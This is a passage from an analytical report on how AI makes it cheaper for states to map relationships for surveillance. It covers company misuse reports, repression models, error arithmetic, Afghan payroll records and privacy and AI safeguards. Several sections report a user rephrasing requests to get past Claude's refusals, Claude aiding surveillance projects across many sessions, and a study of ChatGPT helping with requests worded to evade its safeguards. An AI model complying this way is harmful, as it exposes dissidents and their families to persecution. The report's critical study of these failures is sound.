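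These reports are a poor guide to how common such requests are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and it does not give the number of accounts it examined. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations, so it is unclear whether the company saw fewer surveillance users by then or chose another theme. The companies also see only people who use their services. Several of the customers were already running open-weight models as well, and an agency that used only those models would not appear in any report. The cases therefore probably overrepresent contractors, individual officials and people who told an American company that they worked for the Chinese state.

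Nobody outside the companies has checked the underlying conversations. Pundyk and colleagues relied on Anthropic's report for every case they discussed, and they note that it covers what one company could detect over a short period. Al-Monitor's news story *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) also relies on Anthropic's account, so several articles about the Malian platform share one source.

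Some details in the companies' reports are corroborated. Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, group and politics. The system's features resembled those in a surveillance company's leaked brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Both AI companies also found users who were tracking or harassing the same Chinese dissident, known online as Teacher Li. This overlap is reassuring but not very surprising, because he is among the best-known critics of the Chinese government on X.

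Anthropic's report also contains inconsistencies that only someone with the original conversations could resolve. Its overview of the surveillance cases mentions hundreds of thousands of posts in the Iranian analysis, while the case itself gives 155,216. The report calls the person behind the list of ten citizens a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. On Mali, Anthropic writes both that the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers and that Claude only designed the software for gathering intelligence. Claude probably wrote the component, and a model on the agency's computers writes the dossiers, but the difference matters for establishing what Claude did to a particular Malian.

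OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from appearing vigilant. They sell to governments and businesses that want to know their supplier is watching for abuse, and they compete with Chinese developers. OpenAI introduced its Chinese cases in October 2025 with an argument for "democratic AI" that it had also made to the US government, and Anthropic accuses Chinese developers in its report of misusing Claude. The companies therefore have a reason to choose Chinese cases over, say, those of an American police department, but much less reason to invent a case in which their own product failed. Anthropic admits that its safeguards failed when the user in the police academy case rephrased a request, and that Claude complied over many sessions in another case. Those admissions are among the more credible parts of the report.

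When an operator uploads messages and a model returns a table of people, the company may have both, but neither company has published this evidence. It could count, in a sample, how often the model mistook a friend for a brother or a joke for a debt. In the case of the Uyghurs in Syria, that would give the first error rate for a relationship map that AI made for a security service, at least for ties that people had stated in writing.

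## Models and arithmetic of scale, speed and error

No security service has published an error rate for its relationship map, so researchers have to study the effects of cheaper mapping with models and assumed figures. A formal model describes behaviour with equations or simulated people. It lets a researcher change one factor, such as the cost of surveillance, while holding the others constant, but its results are not measurements of the real world.

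### Network shape and speed

David Siegel's *When Does Repression Work?* (2011) simulates populations of 1,000 people who repeatedly decide whether to join a protest. Each decision depends on the person's own motivation and the share of their contacts taking part. A few people will protest whatever anyone else does, some never will, and the rest join once enough of their contacts have. The government removes protesters by imprisoning, exiling or killing them, either at random or starting with those who have the most contacts.

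How much the government gains from knowing people's ties depends on the shape of the network. Siegel gives the example of seven friends, including one agitator. If all seven know one another, removing the agitator may not end the protest, because two friends who have already joined can keep each other going. If the other six know only the agitator, removing the agitator ends it. In the large simulations, targeted removal cut participation sharply where a few opinion leaders had most of the contacts, while random removal mostly removed followers and had little effect. In networks without leaders, which Siegel uses to represent suburbs or clusters of villages, targeted removal worked about as well as random removal.

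In this model, even a government with a perfect map of the network could not stop a protest by removing some of the opinion leaders if all of them favoured it, unless the government was extremely harsh. Siegel then let people in the model become angry when they lost someone they were tied to. In a network with opinion leaders, a little anger roughly tripled participation, so that nearly everyone joined, because each removed leader had many contacts who became angry. In villages with few ties to the outside, the anger stayed local.

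Speed can make up for not having a map of the network. In Siegel's model, if the government removed the first protesters before their friends had time to react, the protest never grew, the shape of the network stopped mattering, and the government removed fewer people in total. AI could matter most by shortening the time between a first angry post and a police visit. But the government in the model always knows who is protesting. It never removes a bystander by mistake or threatens a protester's mother, so Siegel's results cannot show what harm errors would do.

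Results from other simulations differ in the details. In *Social Networks, Protest, and Repression*, the density of ties among the first protesters did not affect mass mobilisation, whereas in Siegel's simulations better-connected populations withstood repression better.

### Prevention before protest

The government in Siegel's model reacts to people who have already joined a protest. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models a government that tries to stop an opposition group from forming, through surveillance, censorship and similar means, which the paper calls preventive repression. The government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and the group chooses how much to put into organising. More prevention makes the government more likely to stop the group early. If the group isn't stopped, more organising makes the government more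 likely to fall. Better technology makes both prevention and organising easier, since phones help people to organise and help the police to follow them.

Each side bases its choice on what it expects the other to do. A government does more prevention when it expects more organising, but a group organises less when it expects more prevention, because its work will probably fail. Better technology always increases preventive repression because it makes prevention easier and leads the government to expect a better-equipped opponent. Dragu and Lupu find that this holds even when the technology helps only the opposition.

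They illustrate the model with simple formulas, which give these results:

| Level of technology | Government stops the group early | Group succeeds if not stopped | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In the model, increases in technology make the government more likely to fall up to a level of about 0.58, and less likely beyond it. Between 0.58 and 1 the group still tries harder as technology increases, but the government stops so many groups early that the extra effort no longer helps. The scale has no units, so nobody can tell where on it a country with bulk phone records and language models would be.

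The model also changes how to read statistics on violence. Preventive repression is usually less bloody than shooting at crowds, so a fall in killings could mean that a government respects its citizens more, or that it now stops protests before they start. In a later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu (2022) warn against judging a technology by its first use. Activists may adopt a new tool before governments do, but governments can then put far more resources into it.

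Dragu and Lupu's model leaves out two things that matter for relationship maps. It assumes that prevention never creates new opponents, although some of the statistical studies found a backlash. It also assumes that more effort always helps the government, with none wasted on the wrong people. Prevention can fail on a large scale, as it did in Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI-driven street cameras did not keep millions of Iranians from protesting in January 2026, and that the government survived by killing possibly more than 30,000 people.

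### Reach

If everyone has 100 contacts and no two people share any, one hop from a suspect reaches 100 people, two hops reach 10,000, and three hops reach a million. Real contacts overlap. If half of the contacts found at each later hop are repeats, the second hop adds 5,000 people and the third adds 250,000. If nine in ten are repeats, as might happen in a remote valley, the third hop adds only 10,000.

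The result therefore depends heavily on overlap, which a coercer cannot know without the data. A hundred contacts is also a low assumption for phone records, since the Stanford researchers estimated that two hops reached about 25,000 subscribers. A clerk copying one name a minute would need about two working years to list 250,000 people, while software can produce the list in one search.

### Error

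Suppose a population of one million includes 1,000 organisers, and a test correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 organisers and 9,990 other people, so only 8.3 percent of the people flagged are organisers, even though the test classifies about 99 percent of the population correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait, is only 0.1 percent.

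| What changes | People marked | Organisers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,890 | 900 (8.3%) |
| The test catches every organiser | 10,990 | 1,000 (9.1%) |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 1,899 | 900 (47%) |
| The million people include only 10 organisers | about 10,000 | 9 (0.1%) |
| Police test only 100 contacts of a known organiser, 10 of whom are organisers | about 10 | 9 (91%) |

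Wrongly flagging fewer people greatly raises the share of flagged people who are organisers, but catching more organisers barely changes it. The last row shows the reason for the rule that police should start from suspicion of a particular person. A test that is nearly always wrong about the people it flags in a whole population is usually right within a small group where organisers are common. If police extend the search to people three links away from the suspect, they are back to searching the general population.

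A better test could wrongly flag fewer people, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of finding ten threats in a million people. Police can also act only on the strongest matches, as Lermen and colleagues' system did, but they would then miss more people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma, because an autocrat punishes many innocent people with a low threshold for suspicion and misses most opponents with a high one.

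### Relatives

If the police press five relatives of each person the test marks, they reach 54,450 people, or about one in 18 of the population. Only 4,500 of them are related to a real organiser. The total would be lower if some of the people marked shared relatives, and higher if the police pressed more than five relatives of each. Officials in Karakax listed about eight other adults for each detainee. Eight per person would bring the total to 87,120.

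Pressure on the other 49,950 relatives cannot stop any organising, because the people they are related to have not organised anything. By Kalyvas's reasoning, it might even start some, since obedience has not kept these families safe. A perfect test would reduce the number of relatives under pressure to 5,000, but none of them would have done anything either.

### Which stages still need people

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. That is plausible for the first three of the five stages between a record and a threat.

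| Stage | What software can take over | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | taking in calls, locations and posts, as Mali's platform does | finding ties that leave no digital trace |
| Linking | matching names, numbers and accounts | catching mistakes, such as a stranger's identity number |
| Writing dossiers | most of the reading, translating and drafting | choosing targets and checking the result |
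| Visiting | planning and keeping records | nearly all of it |
| Detaining | keeping records | arrests, guards and buildings |

The overall labour saving depends on how much of the work is visiting. Suppose an analyst needs a day to write each of the 10,890 dossiers by hand, or five minutes to check one that a model has drafted. Suppose two officers need two hours to visit each relative, including travel. In a working year of 250 days, the dossiers would occupy 44 analysts without AI and half of one analyst's time with it. The visits would occupy 109 officers either way. Automation would cut the total staff needed by a little over a quarter.

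Coercive control needs repeated contact, though. Calling on every relative once a month would take about 1,300 officers, so saving 43 analysts would cut the total staff by only 3 percent. Even then, there would be only one officer for every 765 inhabitants, whereas the Stasi had one employee for every 175. A government willing to pay for a force of that size could have done the same work on paper, so the savings matter more to a smaller service that could not have afforded the analysts.

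Detention is harder to speed up. Holding one relative of each marked person for a week would fill about 209 places all year round, and holding each for a year would take far more. Zenz found that Karakax, a county of about 650,000 people, issued 187 million yuan in new bonds in 2016 and 2.48 billion in 2018. Eight of the 25 projects that the 2018 bonds were meant to finance involved the camps.

The work also depends on people willing to do it. Zenz cites Wang Yongzhi, the Communist Party secretary of Yarkand county, who released thousands of detainees. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang argues that information alone does not prevent protest, because local police and neighbourhood workers must act on it, and governments used to have little way of checking whether they were patrolling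 and reporting. Phones that report these workers' locations make this easier. They would have made it simple to find the persuaders who sat chatting in a pavilion in Dongyang. Software may therefore make existing officials work harder even where it cannot replace them, although a location record cannot show whether an official threatened anyone during a visit.

### Threats sent by message

A message takes much less staff time than a two-hour visit by two officers. A language model can draft it, translate it and answer the reply, and one member of staff can supervise many conversations. Anthropic's cases include parts of this, though not the threats. The operator recruiting informants in Syria held conversations in a language he did not speak, and the group that impersonated an Iranian activist sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of the activist's contacts at once. If messages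 replaced the visits in the example, they would nearly eliminate the largest item in the calculation.

The police would still have to make people believe the threats. Someone who gets a threat from an unknown number may take it for a scam, or save it and send it to a journalist, whereas an officer who visits in person leaves little evidence. The police would also have to carry out some of the threats. If one threat in 20 led to a week in a cell, they would need only about 52 cell places all year round for the 54,450 messages.

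Nobody knows whether one in 20 would be enough to keep the threats credible. Anastasopoulos and Lian call a government's claim to see everything the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They expect the bluff to collapse once people see the system fail. Relatives would be slower to test it than protesters, since their son may be punished if they guess wrong.

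### More selective, or wider and only apparently precise?

Xu's argument implies that digital surveillance makes repression more selective. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) support this view in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, which models a dictator with poor information about his enemies. In the model, he knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies, a pattern they compare with Stalin's three major waves of repression. If poor information leads to such killing, better information should spare some innocent people.

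This reasoning assumes that the ruler decides how many people to arrest after seeing the evidence, but officials often have a quota to meet. According to VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, Stalin's secret police were judged on whether they fulfilled their plan "limits". If the police must arrest 10,000 people in a population with 1,000 organisers, at least 9,000 of those arrested will be innocent, even with a perfect test. Better data could not lower that minimum and would only let the police record more detailed reasons for the arrests.

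The Karakax list gives some reasons for internment that would fit a whole generation, such as being "untrustworthy" and born in a certain decade. Each entry still looks individual because it includes a name and an age. The verdict for one person interned on that ground noted that the person had no extreme religious thinking.

A system can also be misused when it identifies people correctly. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case to show how officials can manipulate an automated system. The officials had probably identified the right people, but the red codes had nothing to do with infection.

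Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression can also make data less useful for training AI, because frightened citizens hide what they think. In his simulations, described in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), adding more censored Chinese posts barely improved a model's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. This problem probably affects relationship maps less, because few people who keep quiet about politics also stop phoning their families.

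Xu is therefore probably right about someone like Tomas, whose name the police already have. Better data would help them find the right Pavel, but it would help much less with finding unknown organisers among a million people, unless the test became far more accurate and the police had no quota to fill. Xu's finding that counties held more political prisoners after completing the police system fits both views, since the police may have caught more real opponents or more innocent people. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the prisoners had done before their arrest and how many arrests each county had orders to make.

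## Safeguards that limit what data about relationships exists

Software can search records of relationships in seconds, but only if someone has made them. Governments and companies can choose not to collect data about relationships, delete it before it is misused, hide it from other users or stop selling it. The hardest test of these safeguards came in August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The state had recorded its soldiers' relatives and had no plan to erase the records.

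### The payroll of the Afghan army and police

The United States gave the Afghan security forces about $3 billion a year, and more than $750 million of that went to salaries at the defence and interior ministries, according to SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. Some of the soldiers existed only on paper, and other people drew their pay. In January 2016 the American-led command in Kabul began specifying the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, new payroll software meant to stop this. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that the software was still unfinished. The version that included fingerprints, iris scans and photographs went into use in February 2021, six months before Kabul fell.

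The ministries recorded far more data than they needed to run a payroll. An August 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation, reproduced by Red Sky Alliance, reports that the system had at least 40 fields for each person. Techdirt (2021) quotes the article's passage on relationships, which lists the names of the recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) adds that the ministries held the addresses, jobs and family ties of those who vouched.

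In *The Independent Policy Review*, a study for the British government, the retired intelligence official Rimmer (2025) puts the system at about half a million records. A former Afghan security official quoted by Daily Sabah put it at more than 700,000. If each record named a father, one grandfather, one uncle and two elders, half a million records would contain 2.5 million names besides the recruits' own, though brothers and neighbours would share many of them. Someone who had worked on the system told MIT Technology Review that it kept records after a soldier left and had no deletion policy, even for a Taliban takeover.

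### What the Taliban obtained and used

Afghan units burned papers and tried to destroy computers as the government collapsed. Even so, a great deal survived.

| Records | In Taliban hands? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, pension, medical and bank records | yes, according to Rimmer | employment records used to find former soldiers and police, whom the Taliban arrested or executed in 2021 |
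| Pay system with relatives and elders | accounts conflict | no documented case |
| Supreme Court payroll, with judges' families | judges believe so | a visit to one judge's mother |
| American handheld scanners | some captured | one detainee scanned, no match found |

On the pay system, a United Nations employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system". But a former government adviser said that technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks, the contractor, had told him that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed that the United States had taken the servers out of the country. The adviser's account is second-hand, but it reports a loss of access that people saw happen, whereas the UN employee was reasoning from the fact that the Taliban were now the government. Rimmer treats the system as captured,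 but his description relies on the 2021 investigation, so he adds little independent evidence.

A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban held him for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his eyes, and said they would kill him if the check showed he had been a soldier. They found no match. Biometric Update, a trade publication, suggested that someone may have prevented misuse of the data. His record may also have been missing from that scanner, since each device stored only thousands of profiles.

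The clearest report of the Taliban using a family tie to find someone comes from a judge known for her work on domestic violence. Taliban fighters searched her home on their first night in control of her city, found she had fled, and went to her mother's. The judge said her mother lived apart from her father and that only the Supreme Court's system had the address. She may be right, though a court clerk or a neighbour could also have known it.

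Reports from 2026 suggest that the Taliban lack a complete, current database. In July, Afghanistan International's *Taliban Tightens Surveillance Of Former Security Personnel In Southern Provinces* (2026) reported that officials had lists of former security personnel with their fathers' names, addresses, phone numbers and employment records, and were phoning people to check where they lived. A Taliban source's figures for five districts total 3,400 people. In August, KabulNow's *Taliban Seek Details of Former Military Personnel in Daikundi Province, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the Taliban had ordered local councils to write such lists for the Taliban's intelligence agency, and had earlier asked imams in another province to do the same. Both outlets rely on unnamed sources. Officials with a working copy of the pay system would not need to ask a village council for a soldier's father's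 name, although they would still need his current address.

Much of the violence did not require a database. *A barrier to securing peace* (2023), by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), counted at least 800 human rights violations against former officials and members of the security forces up to June 2023, including 218 killings. The Taliban pulled one victim, a police officer, out of a car ten days after the takeover. He told them he was a student, but they looked through his phone and found photographs of him with ministry officials. His family recovered his body three days later.

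Rimmer concluded that by spring 2025 there was little evidence of a campaign of retribution, and that neighbours generally knew who had served the old government anyway. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that a lack of data was not what held the Taliban back. One witness had given him a contrary account of retribution, but he could not corroborate her details. According to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), an advocacy group's summary, the committee heard from more people who described continuing attacks, and it declined to treat his review as conclusive about the risk. The databases therefore put many people in danger, but nobody has established how many deaths they caused.

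### Recording less and planning to delete

Access Now, a digital rights group, argued in a letter with other organisations that mandatory, centralised data collection is always dangerous. The ministries had reasons for collecting some of the data. Many Afghans have no surname, so officials use a father's and grandfather's names to tell people apart, and elders vouched for recruits to keep infiltrators out. But the elders' names were needed mainly on the day of recruitment. The ministries could have recorded that two elders had vouched for a recruit without naming them. They would then not have known which elders to question if the recruit turned out to be a Taliban agent, but that would have been less harmful than keeping the names of perhaps a million elders on file.

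Some Afghans limited the data about themselves by hiding their profession. A former deputy commander told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for his digital identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges it interviewed had also hidden their profession. People could still be identified in other ways. Judges in a Telegram group reported that Taliban officials had arrested a colleague at a passport office in Bamiyan after his fingerprints helped identify him.

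Deleting data without a plan is hard in a government's last week, when the people with passwords are trying to leave. If the adviser's account of the pay system is right, the Americans deleted its data by controlling the servers from outside. Nobody could do this for the handheld scanners, which stored profiles on their own drives, or for the bank and hospital records.

Deleting all the records would also have hurt the people it was meant to protect, because soldiers who fled needed proof of their service. Britain refused resettlement to many former members of two Afghan special units that had worked with its own special forces. It later overturned 884 of those refusals after a review that included payment records officials had not previously considered.

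Keeping proof of service abroad is also risky. In February 2022 a British defence official sent a trusted outsider a spreadsheet that appeared to list about 150 Afghans applying for relocation. It also contained hidden details from more than 18,500 other applications, some including family members. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. A committee of MPs found the ministry's tools unfit for a "life-endangering dataset" (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). An estimated 7,355 people became eligible to move to Britain as a direct result of the leak, at a projected cost of about £850 million. A copy that proved service without naming relatives or elders would have exposed fewer people when it leaked. Officials could also have erased the copy in Kabul, and soldiers could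 still have proved their claims.

### Hidden friend lists

Four days after Kabul fell, Facebook "removed the ability to view and search" the friend lists of accounts in Afghanistan, according to the BBC's *Facebook moves to protect Afghan users' accounts amid Taliban takeover*. LinkedIn hid the connections of its users there. Facebook also added a one-click way to lock a profile so that only friends could see its contents, according to CyberScoop's *Facebook, other platforms scramble to secure user accounts in Afghanistan*. In a thread reproduced by Mimikama, Facebook's head of security policy credited activists and journalists with influencing many of the measures.

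Afghans resettled in Britain told Rimmer that the Taliban used social media as a primary way of finding people. No one has measured how many people Facebook's change protected. Anyone who had copied a friends list before 19 August still had it, and comments and tagged photographs still showed who knew whom. A fighter holding an unlocked phone could read everything its owner could. Facebook also kept the lists on its own servers, so the change did not protect users from anyone who could compel the company to hand over data.

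Instagram adopted a similar measure against sexual extortion, in which a stranger obtains an intimate picture, often by posing as a teenage girl, and threatens to send it to the victim's family and friends. The stranger can identify them from the victim's follower list. In March 2022 extorters in Nigeria threatened Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, saying they had captured his follower list and could send his picture to the people on it. He killed himself within hours, and an American court later sentenced two brothers to seventeen and a half years in prison.

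In October 2024 Meta, which owns Instagram, announced that it would stop accounts that behave like extorters' accounts from seeing other people's follower and following lists, or who had liked their posts. The measure depends on Meta detecting the account before it reaches a victim. An extorter can still find names in comments, on another platform or by asking in conversation. Meta's announcement included no figures showing that extortion fell.

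Hiding lists should hinder these extorters more than it hinders a state. A stranger on another continent usually has no other record of the victim's relationships, so without the list the threat to tell "everyone" is vague. A state may have other records, such as the household register that police in Xinjiang have.

### Encrypted messages and who sent them

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. It would stop the kind of extraction that Anthropic described among Uyghurs in Syria if the operator could only intercept messages in transit, but it doesn't protect messages that someone copies from inside the group.

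Encryption doesn't necessarily hide who is talking to whom. In 2018 the FBI investigated Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official, for leaking confidential bank reports. Investigators could see that her phone and a reporter's had exchanged about 70 encrypted messages during a roughly 20-minute period after midnight, even without reading them. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received six months in prison.

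Companies differ in how much of this information they can supply. An FBI guide from January 2021, which a campaign group obtained, lists what investigators could get from each messaging service with the right legal order. WhatsApp could report the sender and recipient of a target's messages about every 15 minutes. It could also supply the target's contacts and identify users who had the target in their own address books. Signal could supply only the dates on which someone registered and last connected. Those two dates were also all it could produce when a US grand jury demanded records in 2016. Because Signal does not keep the other records, its users have much stronger protection than a promise not to share them would give.

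Signal still leaves some gaps. The mobile operator can see that a phone uses it, and Mali's platform flags people who use encryption. Anyone who can watch two phones' connections may notice that one tends to receive data just after the other sends it. The police officer whose photographs gave him away would have been no safer with an encrypted app unless he had also deleted the pictures.

### Finding friends without uploading an address book

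A messaging app finds a new user's friends by comparing the phone's address book with its list of customers. The simplest method is to upload the whole address book, which also gives the company the numbers of people who never joined. Replacing each number with a scrambled code, called a hash, helps little, because there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone with the list of codes can hash every number and look for matches.

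Since 2017 Signal has compared the phone numbers in users' contacts with those of its registered users in a sealed part of the server's processor that its own staff are not supposed to be able to read. This relies on the chip being secure, and researchers have repeatedly found ways into such areas. A cryptographic alternative, private set intersection, lets the phone and server find the numbers they have in common without showing each other the rest. It needs no special chip but uses more data and computation, which matters for a service with billions of users.

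Even perfect contact matching reveals who has an account. In 2025 researchers at the University of Vienna sent WhatsApp's matching service more than 100 million phone numbers an hour and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts, including about 2.3 million in China, where the government blocks the app. They did not learn who was friends with whom, but in Xinjiang the police could visit people just for having a forbidden app. WhatsApp has since limited how fast anyone can make such queries.

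### Law on collection and sale

European law comes closest to treating a relationship as sensitive in itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data revealing things such as ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation, and that such data deserve the same protection. The case arose in Lithuania, which required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including a partner's name, and published the declarations online. One director had refused to file.

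By that reasoning, a company that compiled a map showing who attends a mosque with whom would need explicit consent or another narrow exception, even if it never recorded anyone's religion. The regulation also protects people who are on the map only because of their friends. In 2021 Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for failing to tell non-users what it did with their phone numbers, which it collected from users' address books. WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court.

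Enforcement of the regulation is weaker than its text. In 2024 a data broker gave German journalists a free sample containing 3.6 billion phone locations from Germany. Hungary, an EU member, is among the reported users of Webloc, the tool that Christl and colleagues examined. The regulation does not apply to national security work, and separate rules allow police to process sensitive data when strictly necessary.

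The United States has no equivalent general law, but it now restricts sales of personal data to rival governments. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or limited deals that would give countries including China, Russia and Iran bulk sensitive data about people in the United States. For precise location, "bulk" means more than 1,000 devices. The rule does not cover a list of names, home addresses and phone numbers unless it is linked to other identifiers. A separate 2024 law on data brokers partly fills this gap because it covers address books and logs of calls and texts, with no minimum volume.

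These restrictions protect a Uyghur exile living in Virginia, but not her cousin in the Netherlands if the broker has only the cousin's records. A buyer can also conceal its identity by purchasing through a company in a third country. Neither measure stops American agencies, or governments such as Egypt's, from buying the same data. Brokers' contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how many sales the rules have prevented.

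Under California's Delete Act, a resident can file one request on a state website to have every registered data broker delete their data. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the data, with a penalty of $200 a day for each request they ignore. Brokers constantly buy new records, and they must keep deleting any about that person. The state's independent audits start only in 2028, so there is little evidence yet of how well brokers comply. The act does not cover data that companies collect directly from their own customers, and it exempts some public records. If one sister files a request, the other's file remains and may still show an address they share.

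### People these measures do not reach

A person's privacy depends partly on what their friends share, because software can infer a good deal about people who never joined a platform. When someone uploads an address book, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the people listed in it rights over their phone numbers, but they can use those rights only if they know the company has the numbers. The GDPR does not require the uploader to ask them first, because it does not apply to purely personal activity.

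People whose government owns the registers have even less choice. Afghanistan has issued 18.3 million digital identity cards (McConvey, 2026, *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*). Human Rights Watch found that the register behind them holds each person's marital status, tribal links, and father's and grandfather's names. People need the card to use services (Context, *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*), so a returning refugee who refuses to name his father may go without them. Deletion rules do not help him, because the office that would receive his request answers to the government he fears.

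Some groups cannot do their work without revealing their ties. A church has to say who its priests are, and a union has to publish the names of people workers can call. The religious leaders in Anthropic's case were exposed through published text, which none of these measures would have removed. The problem is more acute for exiles campaigning for a detained brother, who have to disclose the relationship publicly to ask a foreign minister to raise his case.

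## Safeguards on AI models, suppliers and governments

An exile who campaigns for a detained brother cannot hide that they are related, so he relies on others refusing to help exploit the relationship. AI companies can decline requests and close accounts, suppliers can withdraw services, and governments can restrict sales or forbid certain uses. These measures do little to stop an operator who doesn't depend on the companies or governments imposing them.

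### What models refuse

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and reviewed every answer by hand. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 worded to get past its safeguards. The requests in the two sets were for different things, so the difference in results does not measure how much the wording helped.

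ChatGPT helped with 17 of 26 plain requests to write surveillance software, target individuals or infer private traits. These were the closest categories to relationship mapping, which had no category of its own. ChatGPT helped with only 2 of 7 requests for automated systems that monitor people with little human review.

These rates overstate the problem in one respect, because Hussain deliberately included ordinary technical tasks that a town council might ask about, such as placing security cameras. She also warns that the requests are not a representative sample, so the 60 percent figure applies only to these requests. Each request ran only once, and OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answers on the public site, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

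In four cases ChatGPT declined the request and then supplied code for a narrower version of it. A company that judged its safeguards only by the first sentence of each answer would count these cases as successes.

In Anthropic's cases, Claude refused some requests but helped with others in the same operation, a weakness that better refusal training may not fix. In the Iranian operation, it refused explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda but complied with many requests for surveillance software. In the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, it declined to help with covert interrogation or to invent fake personas on a large scale, but it drafted messages meant to recruit informants.

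A model can tell what a request to profile a named dissident is for, but it can't tell the purpose of a request to repair a web page that displays database records from the request alone, because many harmless customers ask for the same thing. The Iranian case probably did contain clues, since the unit had Claude work from the source code of Arman, the state's case-management system, which has fields for beliefs and criminal records. But a model that refused to work on any database with such fields would also refuse to help a probation service.

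### What account bans stopped

Banning an account is most useful before the customer has finished building its system. In June 2026, Anthropic closed the account behind a system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf, which was still a pilot. Anthropic linked the system to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The vendor's leaked brochure had described later stages in which fake accounts would join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect their member lists. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts in preparation but no sign that anyone had used them on real targets. The ban may therefore have come before the vendor collected any data on relationships this way, although the vendor could continue with other tools.

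In Iran the bans came later. One unit had already put its identity-collecting browser add-on to use, and Arman was never on Anthropic's servers.

Safeguards failed most clearly in Mali, because the finished platform uses local models and runs without Claude. The ban may still make it harder for the agency to maintain the platform as phone networks replace equipment and registries change their formats. But the consultant can hire a programmer or use another company's model.

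Banned users may also return or try another company's service, and companies can find out only if they tell one another. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic then found a single user mass-producing political posts in Kenya, although this was an influence campaign rather than surveillance. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, some of the users in Anthropic's report had hidden their location to get around the company's regional restrictions.

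### Models that run without their maker

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it once people have downloaded it, or cut off an abusive user by closing an account. Anyone who has the files can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation.

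Hosted models are still better than open-weight models at large engineering jobs, such as those the Malian consultant used Claude for. Translating messages and filling in templates take less ability, and the user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described staff already using open-weight models for such work. Security services therefore most need hosted models for the jobs that Claude refused least often.

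Restricting open-weight models would also hurt people whom relationship maps endanger. A group that records the testimony of former detainees can use such a model without sending the detainees' names to an American company. Koo and colleagues used one to protect their volunteers' chats.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Cloud companies have more control over their customers because they own the computers. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amnesty International describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Unlike call logs, the recordings include what people said.

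Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including cloud storage and AI, to a unit in Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

Journalists prompted the decision, with some help from Microsoft's own employees. An Associated Press investigation had described the military's use of Microsoft products in February. A dozen employees were dismissed or arrested after protests, according to The New Arab. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments, which also protect customers such as hospitals, had kept Microsoft's staff from looking into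 Unit 8200's records.

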